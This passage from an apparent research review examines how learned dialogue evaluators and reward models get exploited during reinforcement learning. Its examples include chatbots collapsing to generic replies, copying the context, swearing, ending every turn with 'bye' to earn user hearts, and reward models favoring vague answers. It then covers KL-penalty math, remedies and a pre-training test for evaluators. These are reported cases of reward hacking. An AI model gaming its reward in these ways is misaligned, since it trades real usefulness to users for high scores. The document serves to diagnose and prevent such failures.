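The 13 fixed replies are mixed evidence on whether evaluators favor generic replies. ATT's three are the least relevant, because they would be unacceptable in most conversations and so reveal a different fault. Two are strings of swear words, exclamation marks and asterisks, and the third is a misspelled outburst of shame.

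The other ten are fluent, and about six of them seem generic, at least within their dataset. One asks what happened, which would suit most sad stories, and another asks about hobbies, which would suit most strangers getting acquainted on PersonaChat. The other four make specific claims or ask specific questions about a car, being a musician, missing one's childhood, and being a stay-at-home mother who is trying to figure out her life. These four would not fit most contexts, so their high scores show that the evaluator failed to check relevance. Nobody collected human ratings for any of the fixed replies.

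USR's likelihood score provides the best evidence of a preference for generic replies. On Empathetic Dialogues, the policy settled on a reply that begins "I don't know what I'm going to do if it doesn't work out", which could follow many kinds of worry. It scored 0.912, while no dialogue system in the paper averaged more than 0.644 on that dataset, so the result doesn't depend on the doubtful human score. On DailyDialog, the policy's reply began with "i am not sure". A score that favors common sentences would be expected to produce both results. The two replies are 19 and 25 words long, so length can't explain them.

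Six of the ten fluent replies also include a question. Three of these six come from BlenderLM and two from MAUDE, whose scores already correlated with how inquisitive a chatbot seemed to people. A question is a convenient stock reply because it can follow many remarks without responding to their content.

### What a penalty does when scores are compressed

The published training algorithm has nothing to hold Blenderbot near its original behavior. Developers often add a penalty for leaving the starting model. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π / p_start) over the policy's replies, where p_start is the starting model's probability for a reply. With R for the evaluator's score, the policy then maximizes

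average R − β × KL divergence

A larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting model. At the optimum, a small shift of probability from one reply to another can't bring any gain, so R − β log(π / p_start) must be the same for every reply. Rearranging gives

π(r | c) ∝ p_start(r | c) × exp(R / β)

which is also the optimum stated in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026). Training to this optimum therefore multiplies the odds between two replies by exp(gap / β), where the gap is the difference between their scores.

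Suppose the starting model produces "I don't know" ten times as often as a good specific reply, people rate the specific reply 2 points higher, and β is 0.5. If the evaluator reproduces the 2-point gap, training multiplies the odds of the specific reply by exp(4), or 55, making it about five times as common as "I don't know". If the evaluator compresses the gap to 0.4, training multiplies the odds by only exp(0.8), or 2.2, and "I don't know" remains more than four times as common. The evaluator ranks the two replies correctly in both cases, so compression alone is enough to preserve the starting model's tendency to give generic replies.

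Developers can undo this by multiplying all the scores by 5 or, equivalently, lowering β to 0.1, but doing so also magnifies the evaluator's errors. If the evaluator overrates a reply by 0.3, the error multiplies the reply's odds by 1.8 before rescaling and by 20 afterwards.

For an evaluator like ADEM, stretching the scores to match the raters' spread is the wrong correction. For each additional point of score, the best straight-line prediction of the rating rises by the correlation times the ratio of the ratings' standard deviation to the scores'. In Zhao and colleagues' test of ADEM, that is 0.34 × 1.42 / 0.51, or about 0.95. A difference in score therefore predicted a difference in rating of about the same size, so the scores needed almost no rescaling. Stretching them would multiply every difference by 2.8. The lead of 0.43 that ADEM gave "fantastic! how are you?" over true replies would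 then multiply that reply's odds by 11 instead of 2.4.

A small β creates the opposite risk, that the policy will overuse the replies most people prefer. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that when the reward comes from people's choices between replies, the optimal policy raises each reply's share of the preferences to the power 1/β. If 60% of people prefer one of two equally common replies and β is 0.1, the policy gives that reply about 58 times as often as the other, or (0.6 / 0.4)¹⁰. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) also notes that collapse can happen even with a penalty, depending on β.

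*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states that, with no penalty, the optimal policy gives the single highest-scoring reply in each context. That reply can still differ from one context to another. A policy gives the same reply everywhere only if that reply scores highest everywhere or the policy stops exploring before it finds better ones. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing the average reward narrows a policy's output even when the reward is sound. If so, a better evaluator would change which reply the policy settles on but might not make its output more varied.

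### Learned rewards that did not cause collapse

Researchers first tried to discourage dull replies with handmade rewards. Gao and colleagues describe a 2016 system whose reward fell when its turn was likely to draw a dull answer such as "I don't know". *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) reports that judges preferred single replies from a policy trained on handmade rewards 40% of the time and the comparison system's replies 36% of the time. The policy tended to end its turns with a question and sometimes drifted to a less relevant topic. The thesis concludes that no handmade reward can cover everything that makes a good conversation, and turns to a learned reward.

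Li, Monroe and colleagues (2017) developed that approach in *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation*. They trained a classifier to distinguish human replies from the policy's own, and used its estimated probability that a reply came from a person as the reward. They kept training the classifier alongside the policy, updating it five times for each policy update.

Retraining the classifier as the policy changes makes it hard for the policy to score well by repeating one reply. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of human and policy replies, its ideal score for a reply is p / (p + q), where p is the probability that a person gives the reply and q is the probability that the policy does. Suppose people say "I don't know" 1% of the time in some context. If the policy also says it 1% of the time, the reply scores 0.5. If the policy starts saying it half the time, the score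 falls to 0.01 / 0.51, or about 0.02. Deriu and colleagues kept their evaluators fixed, so overusing a reply never lowered its score.

Human judges preferred the resulting model to an earlier one that picked replies by mutual information. They chose its single replies in 62% of comparisons and the earlier model's in 18%, with the rest tied. For short conversations, the figures were 72% and 10%. This doesn't prove that the reward prevented dull replies, because Li and colleagues also removed very short replies from the training data and gave dull ones less weight. A simpler version of their method, which gave one reward to the whole reply instead of scoring each word, still produced noncommittal answers. When asked how long the speaker had had an illness, it replied that it didn't know, while the full version replied, "A few months, I guess."

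The training was also fragile. When the policy learned only from the classifier's scores, its predictions deteriorated badly after a few hours. Once its replies were so bad that the classifier rejected them all, the reward no longer indicated which changes would improve them. Li and colleagues solved this by also training the policy regularly on human replies.

Yi, Goel and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Coherent and Engaging Spoken Dialog Response Generation Using Automatic Conversation Evaluators*, also kept human replies in the training. Using conversations from Amazon's Alexa Prize competition, they trained four evaluators to predict whether a reply was comprehensible, on topic, interesting, and likely to make someone want to keep talking. The correlations with overall human ratings were only 0.2 to 0.4. They used the evaluators to fine-tune a dialogue model, by adding the scores to its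 usual training objective, and to choose among its 15 most likely replies.

| Method | Distinct-2 | Human rating for coherence | Human rating for engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.011 | 2.34 | 1.80 |
| Fine-tuned with the evaluators | 0.011 | 2.36 | 1.87 |
| Choosing among 15 replies | 0.017 | 2.42 | 2.16 |
| Both | 0.017 | 2.55 | 2.31 |

Distinct-2, a rough measure of variety, is the number of different two-word sequences in the replies, adjusted for length. Fine-tuning did not change it, so there was no sign of collapse, but fine-tuning also hardly improved the ratings. Choosing among the 15 replies raised Distinct-2 by about half and made the conversations more engaging.

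A learned evaluator can therefore make replies less generic when it is used only to choose among a model's most likely replies. However, the evaluators may not account for all of the improvement. Yi and colleagues combined the four scores with a ranking model trained to prefer replies with a high BLEU score against the reply on record. That reply was usually specific to its conversation, so this training also discouraged generic replies.

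### Reward models for current chatbots

Reward models for large language models are also learned evaluators, usually trained on people's choices between replies. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead trained one to predict when users of the live Meta AI chatbot would react to a message with a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction. About 0.1% of messages receive one. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the model's average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in how often users actually reacted this way.

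None of the ten versions had trained directly on this reward. When Han and colleagues added it to rewards for helpfulness and safety, they found the following:

| Weight on the new reward | Change in Love Reactions | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | n/a | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

Both of the newly trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye at every turn, especially if the user's message was unclear. Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The policy therefore learned to say goodbye as well as to be warm, despite a KL penalty and two other rewards.

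This is much milder than what happened to Blenderbot, since over 97% of replies contained no "bye". Users did react more often, so the reward model correctly predicted at least the direction of the change. A cheerful farewell is a stock phrase but not strictly a generic reply, because it makes no sense in the middle of a conversation. The drop in follow-up questions is the reverse of what MAUDE produced. The stock phrases a policy learns depend on which features happened to go with high scores in the evaluator's training data.

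Other recent work reports repetitive or formulaic output after similar training. *PEER* (2025) trained a model to give emotional support and found that its replies became increasingly repetitive late in training. *RebuttalAgent* (2026) describes a model for answering peer reviewers that learned to earn high rewards with templated text. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) warns that reinforcement learning often leads to stereotyped output in open-ended tasks, and tests a remedy on role-play. All three added a variety term to the reward. However, a model can repeat a very specific sentence or phrase an empty one in many ways, so repetition and blandness do not always occur together.

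Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured something closer to blandness in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They had a language model rewrite answers to make them vaguer while keeping other features as constant as possible. One vague answer about exercise was that it "supports health, and enhances well-being", while the specific version explained how losing visceral fat lowers the risk of diabetes. They checked whether four reward models and three commercial language models preferred the vague version, and compared the results with the majority choice of three people on 100 pairs.

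The reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs that tested vagueness, and they chose the vague answer much more often than people did. The commercial models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all since superseded) also favored vague answers more than people did. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague claims are harder to prove wrong, so raters may penalize them less in the data used to train reward models.

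These vague answers are still about exercise, so they are less generic than "I don't know". The test also used single questions, most of them about language technology, instead of conversations. But the four reward models favor empty answers over informative ones that people like better, and developers use models of this kind to train chatbots. Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't train a chatbot on these rewards, so we don't know how much vaguer its replies would become.

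## Ways to reduce the bias and to test for it

Developers can try to correct a biased evaluator by changing the human ratings, the formula for the score, the way several scores combine, or the training examples. Most of these remedies lower the scores of some generic replies but leave other easy ways to score well. Developers therefore need to test the evaluator itself before they train a dialogue model on it.

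### Asking raters about specificity

ADEM learned from a single overall rating because workers in the pilot survey barely agreed on how specific a reply was. Later studies got better agreement with clearer questions and more preparation. For USR, Mehri and Eskenazi had the raters try the questions on a few conversations, then revised the instructions after a group discussion. The correlation between pairs of raters on interestingness was 0.58 for Topical-Chat and 0.43 for PersonaChat. In *Deconstruct to Reconstruct a Configurable Evaluation Metric for Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, Phy, Zhao and Aizawa (2020) asked four volunteers whether a reply had at least some detail, and got a kappa of 0.46.

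The figures for FED are higher, at 0.79 for "specific" and 0.82 for "interesting", but they are inflated. Mehri and Eskenazi compared each rating with the group's average after dropping the rating furthest from the mean if it was more than half a standard deviation away. The furthest of five ratings is always that far away unless all five are the same, so this rule drops the most divergent rating whenever raters disagree.

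Agreement matters because it limits how well any evaluator can do. If two raters correlate at ρ, the highest correlation an evaluator can expect with the average of k raters is

√(kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ))

If kappa is treated as a correlation, an evaluator's scores could correlate at most 0.35 with one rater's answers to ADEM's pilot question about specificity (ρ = 0.12), and at most 0.64 with the average of five raters. For the question about how common a reply was (ρ = 0.31), the limits are 0.56 and 0.83. Collecting several ratings per reply would therefore have made even ADEM's weak questions usable, but the same budget would have covered fewer replies.

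An overall rating is a poor substitute for separate questions about each quality, because an evaluator trained on it alone gets only a weak signal about specificity. When Mehri and Eskenazi predicted FED's overall ratings from eight separate qualities, "specific" got 10% of the weight and "relevant" got 18%. Equal weights would have been 12.5% each.

USR, FED and USL-H (Phy and colleagues' evaluator) don't learn to score replies from such ratings. Their papers use the ratings to check the evaluators and, for USR and USL-H, to set weights, so the papers don't show how much training on specificity ratings would help. The wording of the rating question also matters. Phy and colleagues told their volunteers to judge detail without considering the context, so an answer like "they were!" would count as having no detail, even if it is specific in context.

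### Removing information about length

Lowe and colleagues suggested removing all information about length from ADEM's vectors but left this for future work. They cited a method by Edwards and Storkey that trains a second network to recover the unwanted information from a vector while training the encoder to prevent this.

ADEM's formula allows a simpler version. Let v list the covariance of each of the 50 numbers in the candidate's vector r̂ with the reply's length, and replace r̂ with

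r̂ − v (v′r̂) / (v′v)

Every number in the new vector has zero covariance with length. For a fixed context and reference, ADEM's score is a weighted sum of these numbers, so it isn't linearly correlated with length either. The score could still be higher for very short and very long replies than for medium ones. The correction also discards any information about quality that lies in the direction of v.

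Even a perfect correction for length couldn't separate "I don't know" from "they were!", which is about equally short.

### Subtracting the probability of the reply

A likelihood score favors common sentences because it includes log p(r), the reply's probability regardless of context. Li and colleagues subtract some of it:

score = log p(r | c) − λ log p(r)

With λ = 0 this is the ordinary likelihood, and with λ = 1 it is pointwise mutual information. The table shows its values for the two replies to the movie suggestion and for an invented string of garbled words.

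| Reply | log p(r \| c) | log p(r) | Score, λ = 0.5 | Score, λ = 0.8 | Score, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question about the Turing film | −11.5 | −16.1 | −3.5 | 1.4 | 4.6 |
| "I don't know" | −3.9 | −4.6 | −1.6 | −0.2 | 0.7 |
| Garbled words | −40 | −48 | −16 | −1.6 | 8.0 |

The film question scores higher than "I don't know" once λ exceeds 0.66, but above 0.89 the garbled reply scores higher than both. Its two log-probabilities are very low, and language models estimate such values badly, so an error of a few points can produce a large difference between them.

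Subtracting log p(r) penalizes fluent replies as well as generic ones, and Li and colleagues found that their model tended to choose ungrammatical replies even with λ below 1. The bad grammar usually came late in a sentence, while the first few words largely determine the rest, so they applied the penalty only to the first few words and added a term for length.

They also used a second version of the formula. By Bayes' theorem, log p(r) equals log p(r | c) + log p(c) − log p(c | r), and log p(c) is the same for every reply to a given context. The score can therefore be written as

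(1 − λ) log p(r | c) + λ log p(c | r)

The new term measures how well one could guess the context from the reply. "I don't know" gives almost no clue to the context, while the film question gives a strong one.

| Method of choosing replies | BLEU, Twitter | Distinct-2, Twitter | BLEU, film dialogue | Distinct-2, film dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 4.31 | 0.107 | 1.28 | 0.014 |
| Subtracting log p(r) | 4.86 | 0.175 | 1.74 | 0.066 |
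| Adding log p(c \| r) | 5.22 | 0.270 | 1.44 | 0.030 |

Both versions made the replies more varied and closer to human ones. The experiment's design explains part of the BLEU gains, because Li and colleagues tuned the weights on BLEU and chose the Twitter test conversations partly because they were interesting. An older system based on machine translation had a higher distinct-2 on Twitter (0.351) but a BLEU of only 3.60, so variety alone doesn't make replies good.

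These results come from choosing replies, not evaluating them, but the second version should suit an evaluator better than a chatbot, because p(c | r) can't be calculated until the reply is finished. An evaluator always receives a finished reply, whereas Li and colleagues had to generate a long list of candidates and rerank it. *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?* (2018) points out that this works only if the list is diverse enough. USR's likelihood score could use the first version just as easily, by running RoBERTa with and without the context and subtracting the second result from the first.

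Mutual information also rewards copying, and better probability estimates wouldn't fix this. Suppose people repeat the other speaker's sentence word for word once in 10,000 replies, and that this sentence has an overall probability of 1 in 10 million. The ratio of the two probabilities is 1,000 and its logarithm is 6.9, well above the film question's 4.6. A policy that maximized mutual information could therefore learn to repeat the context instead of saying "I don't know". This may partly explain why two of the policies trained on USR's retrieval score learned to copy, since an ideal score of that kind depends only on mutual information.

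Training a dialogue model directly on mutual information carries the same risk. *Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization* (2018) trains a model to maximize a lower bound on the mutual information between query and reply, using a backward model that predicts the query from the reply. A reply that repeats the query would make this prediction trivial, so such a system needs something else to discourage copying. The method also includes adversarial training, which may help.

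### Adding a term for engagement or specificity

Another approach combines the existing score with a score for a quality it misses. In *Predictive Engagement*, Ghazarian and colleagues averaged BERT-RUBER's relevance score with the output of a classifier for engaging replies. They had few ratings of single replies, so they first trained the classifier on conversations from a chatbot competition, giving each reply the rating that people had given the whole conversation. On a sample of 297 replies, these ratings had a correlation of 0.60 with crowdworkers' ratings of the individual replies. They then trained the classifier further on 300 labeled pairs from DailyDialog.

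| Replies tested | Relevance only | Engagement only | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 generated | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| 300 human | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| All 600 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.64 |

These are Spearman correlations with ratings of overall quality. The engagement score helps most on human replies, which are nearly all relevant, so raters have little besides engagement to judge. It makes little difference on the generated replies, many of which are off topic, and the Pearson correlation there falls from 0.55 to 0.48.

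The result for all 600 replies may overstate how well the method works. About half of the 300 labeled pairs had human replies, which were mostly engaging, and the other half had generated replies, which mostly weren't. The classifier could have learned to recognize machine-written text, which would help on a test that mixes human and generated replies. But that can't explain the correlation of 0.52 on human replies alone.

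In one of the paper's examples, someone suggests reminding people to go slowly at first and gets the nearly generic reply "OK. Anything else?" Raters gave it 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.92 for a specific reply in another conversation. The two replies' relevance scores were 0.84 and 0.99, a gap of only 0.15. Averaging relevance with engagement widened the gap to 0.45, close to the raters' 0.50.

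A plain average lets one quality make up for the lack of another, so an exciting but irrelevant reply can still do well. Phy and colleagues designed USL-H to prevent this by counting specificity only to the extent that the reply makes sense:

score = α₁U + α₂S + α₃SL

Here U is how understandable the reply is, S is how sensible it is in context, L is how specific it is, and the weights α add up to 1. With equal weights, a sensible reply with no detail scores 0.67, and a detailed reply that makes no sense scores 0.33. A plain average would give both 0.67. The new formula fits the volunteers' overall ratings better, because the volunteers rated sensible replies without detail well above detailed ones that didn't make sense.

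Phy and colleagues define L as the negative log-likelihood that BERT gives the reply without its context, rescaled to between 0 and 1. This is essentially −log p(r), the same correction that Li and colleagues apply. Multiplying L by S should keep garbled or irrelevant replies from scoring well, as long as S is accurate.

On 250 replies, USL-H correlated only slightly better with the overall ratings than the sensibleness score alone did (Pearson correlations of 0.702 and 0.687). Phy and colleagues took the weights from a regression on the same volunteers' ratings, which could account for part of the difference. Averaging the scores did worse, at 0.634 with equal weights and 0.531 with the regression weights.

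USL-H also still scores generic and specific replies too close together. In one example, a shop assistant asks a customer to come back next week. Raters gave the generic reply "Yes. That would be fine." 0.75 and the specific reply "Sure. What day is best to come by?" 1.0. BERT-RUBER scored them 0.97 and 0.98, and USL-H scored them 0.67 and 0.71. USL-H's gap of 0.04 is wider than BERT-RUBER's 0.01 but much narrower than the raters' 0.25.

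Phy and colleagues also tested such scores as a way to select replies. They built a variant of USL-H with empathy in place of specificity, and had each evaluator choose the best of 100 generated replies to each of 50 contexts. Judges looked for the reply that made more sense and showed more understanding of the other person's feelings. They preferred the empathy variant's choice to the sensibleness score's by 22 to 17, with 11 ties, and to the specificity variant's by 30 to 4, with 16 ties. By this standard, adding the specificity term seems to have made the choices worse than using the sensibleness score alone. The test is a little unfair because the judges weren't asked about specificity, but a score that rewards rare words may well pick strange replies out of 100.

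### Training against machine replies

Lowe and colleagues also proposed combining ADEM with a classifier meant to distinguish a dialogue model's replies from human ones. A model that keeps giving generic replies would be easy to recognize and would get a low score. In the USR paper, Mehri and Eskenazi object that such a classifier treats every human reply as perfect and every generated one as flawed.

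The classifier also learns to recognize only the model it was trained against. If people say "Sounds good" in 1% of replies and that model says it in 0.1%, the ideal score for the phrase is 0.01 / 0.011, or 0.91. A new policy could therefore score well by switching from "I don't know" to "Sounds good". This may be a milder version of the failure of ATT, which rewarded strings of swear words. Retraining the classifier alongside the policy corrects such errors, but it also changes what the scores mean, so they can't be used to compare systems.

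Recent work on reward models adds training examples aimed at a known bias, much as adversarial negatives do for relevance. Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned reward models on artificial pairs of answers that differ in features such as vagueness and length. Averaged over five features, the models' rate of disagreement with people fell only from 39.4% to 32.5%.

The variety terms in PEER and RebuttalAgent don't correct the evaluator itself. Li and colleagues had found a decade earlier that rewarding variety has a limit. When they added a method to diversify the candidate replies, the wording varied more but the meaning didn't, so "I don't know" might appear next to "I haven't a clue".

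### A test to run before training

None of these remedies guarantees that an evaluator is safe to use as a reward, but a cheap test can expose the main faults. It needs a few hundred contexts with their human replies, and consists of four steps:

1. Choose ten stock replies before looking at any scores, and submit each one after every context. Count how often it beats the human reply.
2. Do the same with a copy of the last turn of the context.
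3. Do the same with the human replies shuffled, so that each one follows the wrong context.
4. Have people rate a sample of all these replies, and compare the spread of their ratings with the spread of the evaluator's scores.

The ten replies should include questions as well as statements, and long replies as well as short ones, since a generic reply from a current chatbot may fill a paragraph. Choosing the replies before scoring them avoids picking them for their high scores, as Sai and colleagues may have done with "fantastic! how are you?". With 400 contexts, the standard error of each win rate is at most 2.5 percentage points.

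The table below uses invented numbers to show the test on five contexts, with two stock replies instead of ten. Each cell gives the evaluator's score and then the human rating, both from 1 to 5.

| Context | Human reply | "I don't know." | "That sounds great!" | Copy of context | Shuffled human reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests a movie | 3.4 / 5 | 3.1 / 3 | 3.5 / 4 | 3.6 / 1 | 2.6 / 1 |
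| Asks about the oysters | 3.0 / 5 | 3.2 / 3 | 3.4 / 1 | 3.5 / 1 | 2.7 / 1 |
| Has a cold | 3.3 / 4 | 3.1 / 2 | 3.4 / 1 | 3.2 / 1 | 2.5 / 1 |
| Has lost a job | 3.2 / 5 | 3.0 / 2 | 3.3 / 1 | 3.6 / 1 | 2.8 / 1 |
| Is getting a puppy | 2.9 / 4 | 3.1 / 2 | 3.1 / 4 | 3.4 / 1 | 3.0 / 2 |
| Average | 3.16 / 4.6 | 3.10 / 2.4 | 3.34 / 2.2 | 3.46 / 1.0 | 2.72 / 1.2 |
| Beats the human reply | n/a | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

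The evaluator scores the shuffled replies below the real ones four times out of five, so it uses the context. Otherwise, the shuffled replies would score higher half the time, because they come from the same pool as the real ones.

The evaluator scores "I don't know" only 0.06 below the human replies on average, while raters put it 2.2 points lower. It fails to penalize the reply but doesn't score it above the human ones. "That sounds great!" outscores the human reply every time, even after news of a lost job, which suggests that the evaluator rewards the sentence itself regardless of context. If most of the ten stock replies outscored the human ones and raters disliked them, that would show that the evaluator favors generic replies in general. One winner out of ten suggests that it favors particular wording.

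Copying the context gets the highest average score, which means that the evaluator scores repetition as if it were relevance. Training a policy on this score would reward copying the context more than saying "I don't know".

The evaluator's scores for all 25 replies have a standard deviation of 0.29, about a fifth of the raters' 1.48. Rescaling could correct this compression if it were the only fault, but the evaluator also fails to score all the stock replies and copies clearly below the human replies, and rescaling would make that worse. On the ten human and shuffled replies, which resemble an ordinary test set, the evaluator's scores have a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with the raters' scores, and the best straight-line fit multiplies the evaluator's scores by about 5. Over all 25 replies, the correlation is 0.06. Multiplying the scores by 5 would increase the copy's lead over human replies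 from 0.30 to 1.5.

Developers should also score the replies of the model they intend to train. Training starts from these replies, which are usually worse than what people write. If they averaged 3.0 in this example, the model could raise its reward to 3.1 by switching to "I don't know", even though human replies score higher.

Ten stock replies can't cover every reply a policy might learn to overuse. Developers would be unlikely to think of Blenderbot's question about what kind of car someone got, for example. They can uncover such replies by doing a short training run and counting how often the most common reply appears. They can then add these replies to the list and repeat the test on the corrected evaluator.
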